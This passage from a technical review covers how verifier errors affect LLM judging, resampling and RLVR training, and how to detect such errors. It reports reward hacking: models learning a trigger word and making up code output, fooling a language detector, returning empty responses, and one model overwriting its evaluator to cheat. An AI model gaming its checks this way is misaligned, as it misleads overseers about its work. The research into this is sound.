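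The judges rejected more correct answers as the problems became harder. Gupta and Joshi report that the study's false-negative rate was 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest.

Judges often solve the problem themselves and then compare the results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the same colour, and the bags match only if he moves one of those two, so the probability is 2/6 = 1/3. A small model gave this answer. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, also counted two balls out of six that would work, but then gave 1/5 as the correct answer and rejected the solution.

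To estimate how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, that model detected a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the wrong rejections. This supports their explanation, but the other 60.9% had no detected mistake of this kind.

A judge that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than chance on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the right answer is A, the other options are B and C, and the judge wrongly settles on B. It accepts every response of B and rejects every response of A or C. If the wrong responses are evenly divided between B and C, the false-negative rate is 100%, the false-positive rate is 50% and J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues found judges that performed below chance on hard reasoning problems, some of which had only three options, and give this explanation.

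Better judges do not fully solve the problem. On mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 10% to 30% of the time, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at about 0.65 (a J of about 0.3), even for the models that were best at solving such problems. Being able to solve a problem is evidently not the same as being able to spot someone else's mistake in it. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but their averages as judges still differed by about 0.1.

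### Wrong answers from stronger models

Whether a verifier rejected a wrong answer depended more on the strength of the model that wrote it than on the difficulty of the problem. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, so its J on Qwen3-32B's solutions would be only 0.17 even if it accepted every correct one.

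Differences in problem difficulty cannot explain this fall. Stronger models fail mainly on hard problems, so a judge could do worse on their solutions because the problems are harder. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution. They randomly chose one wrong solution per problem from each model, repeated the choice eight times and averaged the results, so the 68% and 17% come from the same problems in equal proportions. The pattern also appeared in general knowledge and reasoning, with nearly all the judges, and with two other prompts. The judges that showed it included one with 235 billion parameters and two that reason at length before answering.

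The models still differ in other ways after this control. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, while Llama-3.1-8B comes from a different developer. Models from one family may make similar mistakes, or may be more likely to accept answers written in each other's style. Zhou and colleagues mention a study by Lu and colleagues in which judging across families was particularly effective. A shared family could therefore exaggerate the effect in this comparison, although it cannot easily explain a similar trend among judges from several families.

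Faulty answer keys could also contribute to the fall, and the control makes them more likely to matter. A strong model may solve an easy problem correctly all 64 times, so the problem drops out of the comparison. But if the key is wrong, every model appears to fail the problem, and it stays in. The strong model's supposed mistake may then be the right answer, and the judge is right to accept it. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two language models to recognise equivalent answers, but all of these relied on the key. For faulty keys to explain the whole fall to 17%, though, three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed mistakes would have to be correct, assuming the judge rejected 68% of truly wrong solutions by either model and accepted every right one.

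The most convincing explanation is that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see. In one problem, the task is to find the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified the sum as odd when exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case among the even ones and got a probability of 1 instead of 13/18. A judge can reject this solution just by noticing the contradiction. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

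Zhou and colleagues had a language model check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These visible faults were less common in solutions from stronger models. This is still a correlation. A direct test would be, for instance, to remove the contradiction from a weak model's solution, keep its wrong answer, and show both versions to the same judge. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the claim that something about stronger models' solutions, and not merely the difficulty of the problems, makes their mistakes harder to detect. The lack of visible faults is probably a large part of the cause, but nobody has measured how large.

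The result may not carry over to judges that have an answer key. Such a judge can compare final answers without finding the flaw in the argument, so a consistent but wrong argument should mislead it less. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that the errors of checkers with a key shift as models improve. *From Accuracy to Robustness* offers some support for this hypothesis, because its rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. However, those errors are false negatives, whereas the judges without a key accepted more wrong answers.

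## When outputs are selected or trained against the verifier

A wrong output that a verifier accepts does limited damage if people only want a score, but more if a program keeps whatever the verifier accepts. For example, a program can sample outputs from a model until the verifier accepts one, or a training algorithm can make accepted outputs more likely. Both procedures remove the wrong outputs that the verifier catches and keep the ones it misses.

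### Sampling until the verifier accepts

Suppose a program draws outputs for one problem and returns the first that the verifier accepts. Let p be the share of the model's outputs that are good, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. Each draw has three possible results:

- a good output that the verifier accepts, with probability p(1 − b);
- a bad output that the verifier accepts, with probability (1 − p)a;
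- a rejection, with the remaining probability r.

After a rejection, the program draws again with the same probabilities. The chance that it eventually returns a good output is therefore

p(1 − b)(1 + r + r² + ...) = p(1 − b) / (1 − r) = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

This is also the verifier's precision on a single draw, so drawing more outputs can't improve it. With the error rates used earlier, a = 5% and b = 10%, the precision is about 15% if p is 1%. The table shows the results when the program limits the number of draws.

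| Maximum draws | Returns a good output | Returns a bad output | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 15.3% | 84.4% | 0.2% |

Extra draws make the program more likely to return something, but it always returns more than five bad outputs for every good one.

False negatives do less harm here. If the verifier never accepts a bad output, everything the program returns is good, and wrong rejections only mean that it has to draw more outputs. In the example, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the accuracy from 15% to 65%, whereas eliminating false negatives would raise it only to 17%.

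The formula applies to one problem at a time. Across many problems, extra draws can lower the accuracy of the outputs the program returns. Suppose a model gives a good output 90% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the other half, with the same error rates as before. About 94% of the outputs accepted on the first draw are good. By the tenth draw, the program has finished nearly all the easy problems, so only about 15% of the outputs accepted on that draw are good.

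Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to decide which accepted programs were correct. On HumanEval, they drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. Programs that passed the original tests were less often correct when they came from weaker models. For several models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was so low that even unlimited draws could not match the accuracy of a single draw from GPT-4o.

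Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Even if the verifier's error rates are the same for both models, the weaker one has a smaller p in the formula, so a smaller share of its accepted programs is correct.

They also calculated how many draws a user should allow. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost between zero and eight points, and returning nothing scored zero. When wrong programs were penalised, the best limit was often below ten draws, even though drawing more carried no penalty. For some weak models it was zero, meaning the user would do better not to use the model. The wrong programs that passed the tests were also less readable than the correct ones. For example, they more often broke the naming rules in the prompt.

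If a verifier gives a score instead of a verdict, people can partly solve this problem by raising the cut-off. Suppose a stricter cut-off reduces the false-positive rate, a, in the first example from 5% to 0.05%, but raises the false-negative rate, b, from 10% to 90%. The accuracy rises from 15% to 67%, but the average number of draws rises from 17 to about 670. Youden's J, which is 1 − a − b, falls from 0.85 to 0.10 even though the accuracy improves, so it is a poor guide to resampling. The accuracy depends instead on the ratio (1 − b)/a.

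Dorner and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Gupta and Joshi summarise, studied such cut-offs theoretically and found that the best accuracy resampling can reach depends on how the verifier performs when it is strict enough to accept almost no wrong outputs. Experiments with only a few draws cannot predict that best accuracy.

Developers also resample to collect training data, keeping the solutions that a verifier accepts. Stroebl and colleagues warn that false positives then enter the data as examples of correct work.

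### Random errors and the speed of learning

RLVR trains the model on the verifier's verdicts, commonly with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. To calculate a response's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the verifier accepts two of eight responses, for example, the average reward is 0.25, each accepted response has an advantage of about 1.73, and each rejected one has about −0.58. GRPO then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

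Suppose the verifier's errors are random, with rates that depend only on whether a response is good. If it accepts bad responses with probability a and rejects good ones with probability b, the expected reward is a for a bad response and 1 − b for a good one. The gap between them, (1 − b) − a, is Youden's J. If the verifier accepts 20% of bad responses and rejects 30% of good ones, the gap is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Good responses still get a higher reward on average, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, but with a weaker signal.

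*Rate or Fate?* derives from this how p, the share of good responses to a problem, changes during training:

dp/dt = η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so p rises towards 1 if J is positive, falls towards 0 if J is negative, and does not change systematically if J is zero. Rad and colleagues, who did this analysis, therefore predict that noise affects the rate of learning but not its "fate", as long as J stays positive. The equation also implies that if the model never solves a problem, p stays at 0 even with a perfect verifier.

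In this theory, false negatives slow the last stage of learning more than false positives do. Once nearly all responses are good, the share of bad ones shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier has no false negatives and 1/t if it has any, where t is training time. Doubling the training time therefore cuts the remaining bad share to a quarter without false negatives, but only to a half with them. This is because, without false negatives, every rejected response is bad, and GRPO gives a rare rejection a very large negative advantage. With false negatives, most of the rejected responses at this stage are good.

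To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But within the fixed training length, runs with flipped verdicts did not catch up with the run that used correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with correct verdicts. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

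More training may not close such a gap. Developers often add a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model. Gupta and Joshi point out that with this penalty, Rad and colleagues' equations predict that p settles at a value below 1 that depends on J. The prediction that noise changes only the speed applies to training without the penalty.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether extra computing power could make up for a noisy verifier, using two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The experimenters added false positives and false negatives at controlled rates and varied the number of responses per problem. Adding responses gave diminishing returns, and a gap in accuracy remained. False negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did, the reverse of Rad and colleagues'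 result on code.

This is good evidence that more responses per problem do not compensate for a worse verifier, but it does not clearly refute *Rate or Fate?*. The equation describes the average update. Extra responses make the estimate of that average more accurate but do not make the average larger, so they should not speed up learning much even if the theory is right. A direct test would run the noisy training for many more steps.

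Other experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe show that J alone does not predict how much noise a model can tolerate. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which gives a J of 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

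### Correcting the updates

If developers know how often the verifier errs, they can adjust the training algorithm to compensate. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this.

The "backward" correction replaces the reward R with

(R − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A good response has an 80% chance of acceptance, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A bad response has a 10% chance, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

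The backward correction needs both error rates and becomes unstable if the verifier is poor. With a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50%, J is 0.1, so the corrected rewards are 6 for an accepted response and −4 for a rejected one. These rewards are still right on average, but each is far from the true reward of 1 or 0.

The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. It weights accepted responses by b and rejected ones by b − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A good response has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a bad one has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training therefore leaves good responses alone and makes bad ones less likely. The expected update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier, but is J times as large.

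Developers have to apply either correction after GRPO has compared the rewards within a group. If they applied the backward correction earlier, it would have no effect, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another does not change how many standard deviations each reward is from the group's average.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language-model judge recheck a random sample of the rejected responses. For example, if a rule-based checker accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, and the judge overturns 10 of the 40 rejections it rechecks, that suggests about 100 false negatives. Adding these to the 600 accepted responses gives 700 correct responses, so the estimated rate is 100/700, or about 14%. This assumes that the judge's decisions are right and that all 600 accepted responses are correct.

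Training with the forward correction raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by a modest 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with training on the rule-based checker's uncorrected rewards. Rewarding the responses that the judge accepted after the checker had rejected them, without changing the update, gave a lower average than the checker's rewards alone for three of the four models.

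Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for all responses, but they can still work when the rates vary somewhat. In the experiment where the false-negative rate depended on the answer's format, uncorrected training lowered a small Qwen model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The forward correction was also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of the error rate. The backward correction did worse when the estimates were too high, because overestimates shrink the number it divides by.

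A wrong answer key is a harder case. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with a model's own wrong answers. The forward correction failed even when they gave it the true error rates. Such a key consistently rewards the mistake that the model tends to make, and no single error rate describes that. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that a model can learn to trigger.

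### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A systematic error can become more or less common as training changes the model's responses. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with a task that has a perfect verifier: adding and subtracting several decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. Because they could compute every correct answer, they could deliberately add errors to the verifier and still track the model's true accuracy.

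They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems and four responses to each. The team added one kind of error at a time:

- random errors, in which the verifier wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected 20% or 50% of responses;
- false negatives that depended on format, such as rejecting correct responses that contained `\[`, which starts a displayed formula in LaTeX;
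- false negatives for correct responses in English;
- false positives for answers close to the right one, for example within 10%;
- false positives for any response that contained a certain word, either "Certainly" or "python".

The table shows how often the trained models solved 500 new problems.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
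| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly caused delay, in which the model learned more slowly but ended near the level of error-free training. OLMo was a partial exception, ending 13.5 points below that level when trained with 50% random false negatives.

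Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected `\[`, they stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic normally. The verifier that rejected English initially rejected nearly every correct response, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words. If a verifier rejects every response to some type of problem, whatever its form, the model cannot avoid the false negatives and receives no useful signal on that type.

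When the verifier accepted near misses, accuracy rose and then levelled off well below the level reached with error-free training. After about 50 steps, the verifier was accepting almost every response, right or wrong. If all four responses to a problem get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing more from that problem.

The outcome depended heavily on the behaviour that went with each trigger word. The model trained with "Certainly" began its responses with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. The model trained with "python" wrote Python code for the calculation but could not run it, so it made up the output. In one example, it reported −33.054 for the problem above.

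This collapse does not fit the rule that only a negative J makes a model worse. The verifier still accepted every correct response, so its false-negative rate was zero and J was one minus the false-positive rate, which cannot be negative. Accuracy can fall anyway. Suppose 10% of a model's responses contain code and are all wrong, while the other 90% are ordinary attempts, a fifth of them correct. If the verifier accepts all the code, it accepts 10 of the 82 wrong responses, and J is 0.88. But a response with code always gets a reward of 1, whereas an ordinary attempt gets 0.2 on average. Training can make code more common much faster than it can improve the arithmetic. *Rate or Fate?* does not account for this because it assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response.

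### How often the trigger appears at first

To find out which triggers lead to collapse, Egashira and colleagues ran about 60 more experiments with OLMo. In each, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular three-word phrase, chosen from those that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. For each phrase they calculated the "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage of the responses that contain it when a perfect verifier gives the rewards. It is positive if responses with the phrase tend to be better than the others.

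| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but only "reason step by", the more frequent phrase, led to collapse. The model trained with it kept repeating the instructions instead of answering. The model trained with "let me verify" learned the arithmetic and never developed this behaviour. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even if they were fairly rare, because the model learned them along with correct reasoning.

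A plausible explanation is that two behaviours compete during training: using a phrase that guarantees a reward and making an honest attempt. At the start, the phrase earns far more reward on average, because an honest attempt succeeds about one time in five. If the phrase is already common, training quickly makes it more common, but if it is rare, the model may reach high accuracy first, after which the phrase adds little to its reward.

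Results from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, are further evidence that the initial frequency matters. It never wrote "python" during the experiment, and its accuracy rose with the same flawed verifier much as it did with an error-free one. The trigger's reliability also mattered. When the verifier accepted responses with "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it.

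A verifier's error rate before training can therefore be misleading. Collapse occurred even when the initial false-positive rate was very low. In another experiment, the team limited the verifier that accepted near misses to those on one side of the right answer. This verifier produced fewer false positives at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that the model learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

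Using a perfect verifier for every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but the team had to use it for every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

These experiments used errors that the team had designed, on a single arithmetic task, but the main patterns recurred with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. Verifiers without deliberate errors also provide some evidence, beyond the judge that Huang and colleagues' model learned to fool with meaningless text. Language-model judges have accepted empty responses, and Gupta and Joshi report a study in which half of the training runs against one such judge collapsed, mostly because the model learned to return nothing.

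### Leaky tests that did little harm

A weak test suite also makes systematic errors, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether training against such a suite damages a model. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One copy's rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about 100 additional tests per task. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and compared the copies on 292 other tasks, using the additional tests for both.

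During training, the copy with the original tests earned rewards 8.4 percentage points higher, but it scored 0.2 points lower on the other tasks. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a drop of less than 1.5 points, and the statistical upper limit on the drop was 0.75 points. The weak tests had inflated the model's training rewards without noticeably hurting its performance on the other tasks.

Training did not increase how often the model made mistakes that the original MBPP tests miss, although it had plenty of opportunity to learn them. About 15% of the programs that pass those tests fail the additional ones, and about half of these are actually wrong. The 15% figure hardly changed over the 400 training steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

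The result probably differs from the "python" experiment because the mistakes had no common trigger. Writing "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task earns nothing on the next, so there was no general habit to learn. The false positives were also concentrated on tasks that Zhang had identified as leaky before training, where 46% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Even on a leaky task, right and wrong programs that pass get the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong ones.

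However, both copies' accuracy on new MBPP tasks improved by less than three points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a quarter of the gain. Zhang ran two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in the share of false positives, but the test for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, could easily have missed a modest increase. The results are also limited to models of at most 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises. A stronger model with more freedom might find a general trick, such as altering the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which a model could overwrite its evaluator. The model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks.

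### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve after RLVR even if the verifier is bad. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Such rewards have a J of zero, so they contain no information about which answers are right. The model still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct rewards.

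Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a step in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update. They argue that clipping strengthens habits the model already had, in particular a code-like style of reasoning that works well for this model. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third team thinks the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and also found gains in other models.

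In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the untrained Qwen model solved 20.6% of the arithmetic problems at the usual sampling temperature but 53.3% at a lower one. It could already solve many of the problems when its likelier answers were sampled more often. Any training that makes a model's output less varied could therefore produce part of that gain, whatever the verifier rewards.

With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers train a copy of the model with random rewards for comparison, use more than one model family, and test on problems published after the models' training data was collected. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards was only 7.7 points larger than the gain from random rewards,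 and only that difference is evidence that correct rewards helped.

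## Finding verifier errors

A model can discover a verifier's errors by trial and error during training, so developers try to find them first. Wrong verdicts look just like right ones, so developers need information that the verifier did not use to recognise them, such as the known effect of an edit, a second program's verdict or an observation of the running system.

### Changing a good candidate

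Mutation testing, which SWE-ABS used to find gaps in test suites, also works for other verifiers. Testers change a good candidate in a way that should either break it or leave it correct, then check the verdict. As with Xin's rewritten answer keys, harmful changes can reveal false positives, and harmless changes can reveal false negatives. Anyone can rerun a case found this way, but it proves an error only if the change had its intended effect.

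The simplest version of this test runs the verifier on an unchanged reference solution. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, has a separate verifier for each of 50 problems that ask for a concrete object, such as a colouring or a tiling. It includes a problem only if the verifier accepts a reference solution. This check catches a verifier that rejects everything but not one that accepts everything, so the team also compares the code with the original problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a valid construction can fail because it is not in the required format, an error the check cannot reveal if the reference solution is already in that format.

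*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* describes a much larger test. In each task, an AI agent sees some inputs and outputs of an existing program, such as a simulator, and writes a new program that should behave the same way. The verifier runs the new program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with the original's, allowing small numerical differences. The researchers released a task only if the verifier accepted the original program and rejected three programs that copied an output from the public examples. Such shortcuts occur in practice. Of 2,781 runnable submissions by one model, 75 repeated a public output and 1,591 gave the same output for different hidden inputs.

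The researchers used 35,873 valid and invalid outputs to test the verifier and set its tolerances. The final version judged all of them correctly, but because it had been tuned on them, this is little evidence of its accuracy on other outputs. The researchers then froze the verifier and made 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks. The invalid cases included outputs with wrong units and outputs that mixed the results of two different inputs.

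| Type of output | Cases | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, structured data | 376 | 0 |
| Valid, geometry | 24 | 6 |
| Invalid, structured data | 752 | 2 |
| Invalid, geometry | 48 | 1 |

The verifier was right in 99.25% of cases, but it rejected a quarter of the valid geometry. All six wrongly rejected outputs were surface meshes, which describe a shape as a set of flat facets. A square face can consist of two triangles or eight without any change in shape. The verifier samples points to test whether one surface covers the other, and this test failed on the six meshes, which were divided differently from the original. The error is systematic, so an agent whose program divides surfaces in its own way could run into it repeatedly. Mutation testing finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for, and the valid changes that the researchers mention from the tuning stage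 include reordering the facets and moving the whole shape, but not redividing a surface.

Two of the three wrong acceptances were circuit outputs that differed from the original by one unit, which was within the verifier's stated tolerance. The verifier followed its specification, but that tolerance may not suit circuits. The tuning cases could not settle this. In them, the verifier accepted every numerical change of up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every change of at least 1.01 times, which confirms only that it applies the tolerance as written.

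Labels can also be wrong. When people reviewed 200 of the cases blind, they disagreed with four of the labels (2%), while the verifier disagreed with the labels in only nine of the 1,200 cases (0.75%). Those nine cases are therefore a good place to look for faults in the verifier, but a poor measure of how often it errs.

### Assertions that never run

A vacuity check tests whether the specification could ever have failed, so it needs no altered candidate. For a theorem, it looks for assumptions that contradict each other, as in the CombiBench problem about infinite words. For a program, it tests whether execution can reach each assertion, a line that states a condition the program must satisfy. If execution can't reach an assertion, the verifier's acceptance is no evidence that the program satisfies that condition, though the program may still be correct.

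*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines a C library of basic data structures from Amazon Web Services. Amazon had verified the library with 169 "unit proofs", which resemble unit tests but cover every input within certain limits. A tool called CBMC searches for an input that violates an assertion. The study took a year and included adapting the proofs to a similar tool, SeaHorn. The paper describes seven faults, six of them in specifications or in code that supports the proofs. The seventh is in a library function, and the researchers did not know whether it causes errors in production.

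Vacuity detection found one of the seven directly. In the proof for a function that swaps two items in a queue, a condition used "and" instead of "or". In simplified form, the proof checked that c was positive only if a was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. No value of a satisfies both, so the check never ran and the proof succeeded. The fault had been there for at least two years.

Amazon was already measuring code coverage, a record of which lines run. The coverage report showed that this check had never run, but apparently nobody noticed. Priya and colleagues point out that lines can go unused for legitimate reasons, so a coverage report has no obvious criterion for passing or failing. A vacuity warning is more specific because it identifies an assertion that no execution can reach.

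Vacuity checks also raise false alarms. A compiler sometimes duplicates an assertion, and one copy may be unreachable while another is reachable, so the team had SeaHorn warn only if every copy was unreachable. The compiler may also delete an unreachable assertion before the vacuity check runs. SeaHorn can report such deletions, but most are unrelated to the specification, and the team had no good way to filter those out.

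Vacuity also led the team indirectly to an error in the specification of a byte buffer. They had at first assumed that every memory request succeeds, which made some assertions unreachable. When they changed the model so that requests could fail, one of the unit proofs failed. The specification allowed a buffer with a stated capacity above zero to have no memory, because it checked the buffer's current length instead of its capacity. Every correct buffer met this weaker condition, so the unit tests had not detected the mistake. The report prompted Amazon to review all its CBMC proofs, and the review uncovered many other problems.

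The faulty buffer specification was weak but not vacuous, since some buffers would have violated it. A vacuity check alone would not have detected the weakness, just as it would not detect the weakness of a sorting specification that requires only an ordered output.

### A second checker

A compiler warning revealed one of the other five faults, and the rest appeared when the team changed something that the original proofs had assumed.

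For example, one proof was meant to confirm that a function detects when the product of two numbers is too large for 64 bits, but its assertion mistakenly tested their sum. Amazon had limited the first number to 0 or the largest 64-bit number because the full range took CBMC too long, and the assertion held for those two values. SeaHorn could check the full range and found a counterexample. For instance, the product of 3 and 2^63 is too large for 64 bits, but their sum is not.

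Amazon then rewrote the assertion to call CBMC's built-in overflow test. But the version of the library that CBMC analyses also uses this test in place of the function. The new proof therefore compares the test with itself and checks none of the code that users run.

In another case, CBMC had analysed a substitute for the function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros. SeaHorn analysed the real function, which contains the fault in the library itself. The function reads the memory in a way that C leaves undefined, so it can return false even when the block contains only zeros.

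When two checkers disagree about the same candidate and specification, at least one is wrong or they interpret the specification differently. For instance, some of Amazon's proofs used variables before giving them a value. CBMC allows such a variable to have any value, but in standard C the program's behavior is undefined, so the researchers had to rewrite these proofs for other tools.

Comparing checking programs is especially useful for finding bugs in them. The Lean project lists four kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean, and runs a public site where anyone can submit another. If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a hundred, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in ten thousand. Real errors may coincide more often, for example because programmers find the same part of the logic difficult. The calculation also doesn't apply when someone deliberately searches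 for a false proof that both kernels accept. Even unrelated bugs can coincide, as they did for the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

Agreement between checkers also leaves the specification untested, since they all read the same one.

### Valid proofs from wrong rules

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this limitation by planting faults. Their AI system plays an unfamiliar video game, infers the rules and writes them down in Python and Lean. It can then prove, for example, that no sequence of moves wins a level within a given budget. Such a proof relies on a certificate, such as a table that gives a minimum remaining cost for each position.

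They tested two ways of checking the results: a Python program that checked certificates, and Lean combined with a separate audit of the theorem statements.

| Planted fault | Cases | Caught by the Python checker | Caught by Lean and the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Python and Lean versions of the model differ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bound the wrong way round | 3 | 0 | 3 |
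| Vacuous theorem | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Theorem about the wrong goal or model version | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Lean did not detect the wrong rules because it checks a statement of the form "if the game has these rules, no sequence of moves wins with a budget of 18". Changing a rule gives a different statement, which may have an equally valid proof. The game itself is not among Lean's inputs. If one game follows the written rules and another breaks them in a way that makes the level winnable, the files are identical for both, so any check of the files alone gives the same verdict. Accepting the proof of impossibility would be a false positive for the second game. A second kernel or a more detailed proof does not help, because neither adds information about which game is real. Checking the files can still expose a specification with an internal defect, which is how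 the audit caught the six vacuous theorems.

Wrong rules also occurred without anyone planting them. Pan and colleagues built two levels with budgets one unit too small to win and ran their system three times on each. All six runs produced valid Lean proofs that the level was impossible. In one run, the system had not learned that a block collects fuel by growing onto it, and proved that winning took at least 20 units when the true minimum was 19. The conclusion was still correct because the budget was 18. Another run reached the correct minimum of 19 from rules that were wrong about fuel in two ways. A correct conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the rules are correct.

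In two of the six runs, a wrong rule made the minimum too high. The researchers told the system only that a win below that minimum existed. This decisive information came from their exhaustive search of the real game. Within four more attempts at each level, the system found the faulty rules by playing and wrote new proofs with the right minimum.

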